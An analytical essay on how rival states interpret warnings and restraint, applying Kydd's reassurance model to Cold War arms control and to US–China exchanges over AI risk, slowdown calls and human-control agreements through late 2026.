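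Reagan had begun to warn of catastrophe too. At Geneva in November 1985, he and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Neither side seems to have treated this as a sign that the other would back down. That fits the theory, since neither side gains an advantage when both admit to the same fear.

Gorbachev's later moves exposed him to real losses. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev had also given up his demand that the treaty restrict Reagan's planned missile defences. Each side's inspectors visited the other's bases at short notice, and some stayed for years outside a missile factory in the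 other country.

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Those divisions would have been among the first to attack Western Europe, so a government planning an attack would have been reluctant to give them up.

### Kydd's account of reassurance

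Andrew Kydd explains in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) why such gestures might work when words had not. In his model, each state is unsure whether the other is trustworthy, that is, whether it would rather cooperate than exploit a cooperative partner. A state can reassure the other by making a gesture risky enough to deter an untrustworthy state but not a trustworthy one.

When the race is a stag hunt, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to hold back too. A state that holds back gets 3 if its rival also holds back and 0 if its rival races. A state that races gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival also races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 3p for holding back and 1 + p for racing. These are equal when p is one half.

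Some invented probabilities show how the gestures differ. Suppose Washington initially saw a 20 per cent chance that Gorbachev was sincere. A sincere leader would announce a test moratorium with a probability of 80 per cent, and an insincere one, looking for easy propaganda, with a probability of 40 per cent. The moratorium should then raise Washington's estimate to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or 33 per cent, which is still too low. If a sincere leader would accept lopsided cuts and inspectors with the same 80 per cent probability, but an insincere one with a probability of only 10 per cent, accepting them should raise the estimate to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67 per cent.

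Kydd applied the model to the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, began withdrawing from Afghanistan in May 1988, cut troops and finally let Eastern Europe go in 1989. Each step gave up something that an expansionist government would have wanted to keep, but a sincere government could accept it because the Soviet Union still had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons.

American officials disagreed about Soviet intentions. When a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan in May 1988 about his phrase "evil empire", he said it belonged to another time. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger hardly changed his view. Keren Yarhi-Milo found in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) that Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz relied heavily on their own meetings with Soviet leaders, while intelligence analysts concentrated on Soviet military capabilities.

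The troop cuts surprised those analysts. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, told senators that people would have called his office crazy if it had predicted the cuts a week earlier. In Kydd's terms, the surprise made the cuts informative. But in January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, still suspected that Gorbachev was trying to divide the Western alliance, and the Bush administration spent months reviewing its policy.

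The strongest alternative explanation is economic. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union retreated largely because it could no longer afford the competition. If so, an insincere leader would often have made the cuts too. Raising that probability from 10 to 30 per cent in the example lowers Washington's estimate that the leader is sincere from 67 to 40 per cent, below the level at which it should cooperate. Economic pressure explains the Soviet acceptance of inspectors less easily, since letting foreigners into a missile factory saves no money.

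This history also gives some support to the weakness position. Gorbachev largely accepted a proposal that Reagan had made in 1981, and many in Washington concluded that American pressure had worked. In 1990 the United States pressed for a united Germany inside NATO, and Gorbachev gave way. But by then the Soviet Union's economy was failing and its allies had left, so the concession is poor evidence that his earlier restraint had damaged his reputation for resolve. Although the West found Gorbachev's promises more believable, it also pushed him harder.

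### Cost, verification and reciprocity

| Act | Cost to a state that did not mean it | Could the rival check? | Did the rival reciprocate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malenkov's warning, 1954 | Almost none | No | No |
| Nixon's renunciation and the 1972 convention | Almost none if it cheated | No | On paper only |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Low at first, rising with time | Yes, except for small underground tests | Yes, until 1961 |
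| Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985–87 | Moderate | Largely | No |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | High | Yes, with inspectors | Yes, with smaller cuts |
| Troop cuts, announced 1988 | High | Yes, as units left | Not at first |

Verification seems to have been necessary, since rivals put little trust in anything they couldn't check. It was not sufficient, because Washington could see that Gorbachev had stopped testing and was still unimpressed. The troop cuts began without reciprocity, so a rival can learn from a gesture without matching it. Reciprocity mattered more for whether a limit lasted. Gorbachev's unilateral testing halt ended after almost nineteen months, while the earlier reciprocal halt lasted almost three years.

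These comparisons can't establish causes. The INF Treaty combined sacrifice, verification and reciprocity, so it cannot show which mattered most. Each of Gorbachev's gestures may have worked only because of those before it, and Reagan was changing his mind about nuclear weapons at the same time. The cases are famous partly because of how they ended, and leaders who kept their fears private left no speeches to study. The Soviet records on biological weapons are also very incomplete, so historians know less about why Moscow cheated than about what it built.

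These four cases are evidence against the idea that warnings automatically make a state look weak, but they cannot rule out that warnings sometimes do. The officials who worried most about looking weak were on the side giving the warning, and rivals suspected a trick more often than a lack of resolve.

### Where nuclear weapons differ from AI

Malenkov feared nuclear war, which both sides could avoid while keeping their weapons. A government that fears losing control of AI thinks building the system is dangerous, so its warning directly affects how credible its threat to keep building is. Nuclear testing is the closest Cold War parallel because the explosions spread fallout even if nobody went to war. But a government that believed its warnings about AI would find it harder to resume development than Khrushchev did to resume testing, because he did not think the tests might destroy his own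 country.

AI is also harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors could count INF missiles and watch a factory gate, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy. AI is more like biological weapons, which Biopreparat developed behind a civilian front. A cap on large training runs, which need a great deal of computing power, would be harder to verify than a missile treaty but easier than a ban on biological weapons. A promise about how a state will use a finished model is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention.

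Private companies do much of the leading work on AI, whereas governments controlled the nuclear and biological programmes. Gorbachev could order a halt to Soviet nuclear tests. To halt AI work, an American president would need a law or the cooperation of several companies, and Beijing would have to believe that they had all complied.

Finally, Nixon and Gorbachev could safely show restraint because they kept nuclear arsenals that deterred attack. A state that limited its AI work would still have that protection if James Fearon is right that AI will not let anyone escape nuclear retaliation. But if its leaders thought a rival's AI might one day disable their arsenal, limiting their AI work would be much riskier than any of these gestures was for a Cold War leader. Accepting limits would then be stronger evidence of sincerity, but fewer sincere governments would dare to do it.

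## How rivals have read AI warnings and commitments since 2022

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Because the two rivals gave this warning together, it didn't make either look more frightened than the other. The United States had also acted alone two days before the summit, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies that trained the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

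American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. If American caution invited pressure, it might have appeared there. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, much as the view that caution signals weakness would predict. The objection won no concessions, and the Biden administration kept its export controls on advanced chips and extended them that December.

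### American officials who rejected caution

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that "hand-wringing" about it would not win the future. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to. Vance was mainly addressing European governments, and he wanted them to loosen their rules for American technology companies.

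Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expressed a similar preference in a January 2026 memo on the Pentagon's AI strategy, where he ranked moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He sounds like the officials Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had in mind, who would rather risk losing control of AI than fall behind. But he was telling his own department to adopt AI faster, and in the same memo he objected to models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. By "imperfect alignment" he may have meant systems that sometimes misbehave rather than systems that could kill everyone. A Chinese analyst could still conclude that the Pentagon wouldn't wait for safety researchers to finish.

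Showing no fear of AI did not spare Washington from having to bargain over its chip controls, although the weakness position implies that a government this defiant should have been hard to pressure. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets that American manufacturers need. In July Washington again let Nvidia sell China the H20, an AI chip it had blocked in April, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this as part of the deal over magnets. In December Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200. Chinese pressure was only one cause, since Nvidia had lobbied for the sales and some officials wanted China to stay dependent on American chips.

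China kept warning about AI risk even as the United States rejected calls for caution. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and in July Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. With Washington uninterested, China could present itself as the responsible power without giving up much.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

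Meanwhile, American AI companies were becoming more cautious than their government. In July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees and executives signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to make it possible to slow AI development. They wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress at the frontier (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories had to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed.

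Amodei wanted the United States and China to adopt a "speed limit" for AI, or at least to promise not to use it to develop biological weapons, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

But in the essay Amodei also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He warned that it would be a "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead in AI (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

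Trump rejected the slowdown within two days, writing that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage and put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also prioritized the lead over China, and Johnson added that AI companies could regulate themselves.

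Beijing therefore heard private citizens express fear and their government deny it in the same week. This makes the episode a poor test of how rivals read official caution, though a better one of whether they interpret warnings from a country's leading experts as warnings.

### The Chinese reading

Most of the published Chinese reaction treated the calls to slow AI as a competitive tactic. A *Global Times* editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The *Global Times* inquiry, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), pointed out that the same companies were still buying computing power, releasing new models and preparing to go public. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, predicted that no company would slow down, because each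 wanted only the others to.

These commentators saw the Americans as determined competitors using fear of the technology as a tool, and they believed the threats to race but not the offers to stop. Their reading fits neither the weakness position nor the sincerity position. Under the first, they would have expected the Americans to yield, but Ma expected them to keep racing. Under the second, they would have thought the fear was real.

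They did see another kind of weakness. Ma said that a front-runner finding it harder to keep its lead wants its competitors to slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Qi supported this with Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. These are judgements about the leader's capability, not its resolve. A rival that believes them has a reason to speed up, since it expects to catch a leader that is already struggling.

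The suspicion was reasonable given what Amodei had asked for. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Chinese official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an American laboratory head who calls for a slowdown is sincere. A sincere one might write an essay that combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls 60 per cent of the time, and one who only wanted to protect a lead might do so 50 per cent of the time. The essay should then raise the official's estimate only to 34 per cent. If the author had instead offered to relax the chip controls in return for a verified slowdown, which a sincere author might do 30 per cent of the time and an insincere one 5 per cent, the estimate should rise to 72 per cent. An offer that does not set the speaker's own side back in the race is therefore weak evidence of fear.

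Amodei might reply that the controls are part of the safety case, because they would give American laboratories a large enough lead to slow down without losing it. That argument is coherent from Washington's point of view, but to Beijing it looks like a request to accept second place. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong whom Forlini interviewed, called the letter "self-serving editorializing" and noted that it arrived just as the gap was closing.

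Some Americans were as sceptical as the Chinese. In response to the July letter, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the companies that "They could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Other critics suspected that established firms wanted rules that would keep out newcomers. So doubts about motive don't depend on Chinese hostility to the United States, though that hostility probably strengthens them.

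Sinofsky's objection isn't decisive, because in a stag hunt even a sincere company keeps racing if nobody else will hold back. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents this argument fairly to Chinese readers. It describes a proposed pause that would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together under verification, and explains that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without making the world safer.

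### Fear-mongering about what?

On 14 September a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the calls for a slowdown. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), an English-language report by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes him as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. Most Western reporters thought he was dismissing fears about AI.

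The Chinese version is more ambiguous. In the Xinhua report *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (roughly, "Spreading AI threat narratives serves nobody's interests"; Wu and Cao, 2026), the reporter asks together about the call to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American national security. Guo answers that spreading "threat narratives" of every kind helps nobody. He could have meant narratives about the threat from AI, the threat from China, or both. The headline of Chen's article in *Global Times*, published the same day, refers to fear-mongering "over China".

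The difference matters for critical risk. If Beijing thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated, American fear is one-sided and could weaken Washington in a contest over who stops first. If Beijing objects only to being cast as the danger, it may share much of that fear. The second interpretation better fits the argument of one expert in Chen's article that no winner of an AI race could escape its risks.

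Beijing also uses state media to bargain, so the tone of these articles is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think. If Xi's advisers had privately concluded that Americans were losing their nerve, they would have had little reason to let a newspaper say so, because it might provoke Washington into proving otherwise. If they had concluded that the fear was sincere, admitting it would have made it harder to demand chips in exchange for an agreement. Accusing the United States of containment would have suited them in either case.

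The tone softened as Xi's visit approached. On 23 September China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) described the American executives' agreement as a rare show of unity that raised the question of how to govern AI effectively. On the day the summit began, the same newspaper published *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Either a change of editorial instructions or ordinary differences between two newspapers would explain the softer tone. Historians could judge how NATO interpreted Malenkov because they have the NATO papers, but nobody outside Beijing has the equivalent for September 2026.

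### Chinese readers who took the warnings seriously

Some Chinese outlets outside the official press have reported American warnings sympathetically. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that the technology outlet AI Era summarised an earlier essay by Amodei faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant". The outlet did so even though the essay described the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat and Amodei was already a prominent supporter of chip controls. In April, after Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk with the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, several Chinese sites carried a commentary that stressed Sanders's concerns and his proposals for an international treaty.

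Some people in China's AI industry also seem to share some of the worry. In a fuller version of Forlini's article, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), the analyst Paul Triolo says that Chinese safety researchers are very concerned about cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control, while most citizens are enthusiastic about AI and hear little about the idea that it might destroy humanity. An engineer at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek drew attention online for comparing Anthropic reaching advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. He evidently thought the technology was dangerous and feared the Americans who warned about it.

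Scientists in a rival state can share concerns about AI risk without accepting limits on the technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a paper and lectures by the computer scientist Gao Wen were an early sign that some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophic risk. Gao, who now sits on the national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI because of one concern or another (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulators to make systems trustworthy instead of holding back the technology.

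A rival who assumed that anyone who fears AI will stop first would be wrong about Gao, and could be wrong about Americans too. Gao may have changed his mind about the danger since his paper, or he may have spoken more cautiously as a scientist than he can as an adviser.

### How Americans read Chinese caution

China also warns about AI, so the same question applies to how others read its statements. Its leaders have talked for years of keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The Carnegie Endowment concludes that at first they seemed mainly to mean national security and the state's own control over the technology. A Science Ministry committee first hinted at more specific worries about advanced systems in ethical guidelines it issued in September 2021. In February 2025 China launched its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025)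 treats the launch as evidence that the debate about safety is evolving rapidly.

Chinese warnings about AI remain ambiguous. DigiChina, a Stanford-based project, discussed Xi's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in its *Forum*. The discussion treats his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" as a possible sign that he worries about models behaving unpredictably. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech used a broader idea of human control, which covers preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. That September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned more bluntly that AI directly threatened the party's control and called for more oversight, according to a New York Times report that Forlini cites.

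American analysts have thus focused on the motives behind Chinese caution. None of those cited here concludes that Xi would back down in a crisis because he had called AI risky. His warnings also earned little trust in Washington, where Bessent was still calling Chinese models "dangerous" in November 2026. The American reading of China looks much like the Chinese reading of the United States, except that the suspected motive is political control rather than market dominance.

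### What the two governments agreed

The oldest area of agreement is nuclear weapons. In October 2022 the Biden administration pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made a similar pledge that year, and in May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to do the same. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

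This looks like partial reciprocity, with the United States binding itself first and Xi matching part of its pledge two years later. The American pledge also covers the information that reaches a president, where AI is more likely to be used, while the joint statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi gave up very little, because a party that insists on absolute command of its armed forces had no plan to let a computer control its nuclear weapons. Neither government can check what software the other uses in its command system. Within three weeks of the statement, Washington had tightened its chip controls and Beijing had banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States.

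President Trump, who had called the fear of AI a hoax, made the next agreements with China at the Washington summit in September 2026. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that refers to "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

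Neither Trump nor Xi agreed to slow AI development when they met in Washington. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank on technology competition, reports that Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. At the meeting, Xi said that AI must stay under human control. The leader with the weaker AI industry was therefore the more cautious one, and the newsletter contains no sign that Trump's side took his words for timidity.

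Public caution explains little of this outcome. The American executives' warnings probably helped to push AI up the agenda, but the president who signed the agreement had rejected them. A shared interest explains more. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Forlini that both governments wanted to stop non-state groups from using AI to attack financial systems or critical infrastructure. A hotline about incidents serves that purpose even if each side doubts the other's sincerity. Both governments also needed results from the summit. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes it as short on breakthroughs, and the channel came alongside Chinese purchases of American coal, tariff cuts on 30 billion dollars of goods each way and two pandas for an American zoo.

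The AI channel will be useful only if the other side answers, and Beijing could ignore it as easily as it has refused other military contacts. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The year before, Beijing had suspended several military talks over a congressional visit to Taiwan.

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording narrowed from "any military decisions" to ruling out autonomy for "major military actions", and finally to saying that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The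 last version would allow a drone to pick its own targets in a battle that a general had ordered, which the first would forbid.

The United States gave up little by agreeing to the understanding, since Pentagon policy has long required appropriate human judgement over the use of force. China also could not easily detect a breach. A person who approves whatever the machine recommends is still involved in the decision, and satellite images cannot show whether that person considered the recommendation.

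Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, but Xi still made the agreement. Bessent said competition with China had no bearing on it. The nuclear statement and new chip controls also came weeks apart in late 2024. Both governments seem willing to set narrow rules for how they use AI while competing to have the best systems. This suggests that tension over chips doesn't rule out every agreement, but it offers much less hope for a cap on training, which would have to limit the competition itself.

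These agreements came under one president who warned about AI and another who mocked the warnings. The second got slightly more from Beijing, which, taken at face value, fits neither position well. But two presidents are far too few to support a conclusion, and AI systems had become much more capable by 2026, particularly at hacking, so both sides had more reason to talk than in 2024.

### What it cost to drop a commitment

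Rivals can learn more from what has happened to AI commitments than from how officials described them. The table covers the main ones.

| Commitment | What dropping or delaying it takes | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| American executive order on AI, 2023 | The president's signature | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | A vote in the European Parliament and agreement among member states | Postponed in July 2026 |
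| American bills to regulate frontier AI | Nothing, as none is law | Still before Congress in December 2026 |
| American pledge on humans and nuclear use, 2022 | A change of policy | No announced change |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Nothing that the other side could detect | No known breach |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Not answering | Untested |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Nothing that the other side could easily detect | Too recent to judge |

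Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Revoking it did him no visible political harm. Keeping it would probably have carried a larger audience cost, because the Republican platform had promised to repeal it. Biden's commitment did not bind his successor, and it gave the other party something to campaign against. If an American president capped AI training without support from the other party, that party might likewise campaign against the cap and then repeal it.

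Biden's executive order on AI is an imperfect guide to how Washington would treat an actual cap on AI models, because it required reports on the largest models but did not limit them, and Biden never promised it to China in return for anything. Still, a Chinese negotiator can see that an American restriction on AI that depends on a president's signature may last only until the next president takes office.

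The European Union's commitment was harder to undo. Its 2024 AI Act was due to apply strict duties to AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the duties to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028.

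European law therefore did change, but slowly and in public. Rivals could see the change coming for eight months, whereas Biden's order was revoked in a day. For a limit on AI training, that notice could be the most valuable part of the promise, because it would give a rival time to restart its own work before the cap lapsed. It is less clear how far this case applies to catastrophic risk, because the postponed duties mostly concern discrimination and product safety, and the Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

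The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) counts three major proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Only one, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A rival can learn something about American opinion from unpassed bills, but not what the country will do. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but a president can't offer a state law to Beijing as a national commitment, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

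Companies' promises have been no firmer. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, citing competitors who were pressing ahead. Seven months later its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. The change is consistent with the belief that restraint works only if everyone joins in, but it also gives some support to Ma Jihua's prediction.

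The Trump administration had made no commitments, but it did more to hold back particular models than any of these promises did. Fortune reported that in mid-2026 export-control rules forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. American companies lost sales as a result, and a state that thought AI harmless would have no reason to impose such limits. But Qi's experts did not mention the episode, and Beijing could easily see it as one more export control, because the rules governed who could use the models and nobody stopped training.

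The suspensions showed that Washington can make its private laboratories comply, at least for a few weeks and for a model already on sale. That partly answers a doubt that a Chinese negotiator ought to have about any American promise. Whether Washington could keep a company from secretly training a new model remains untested.
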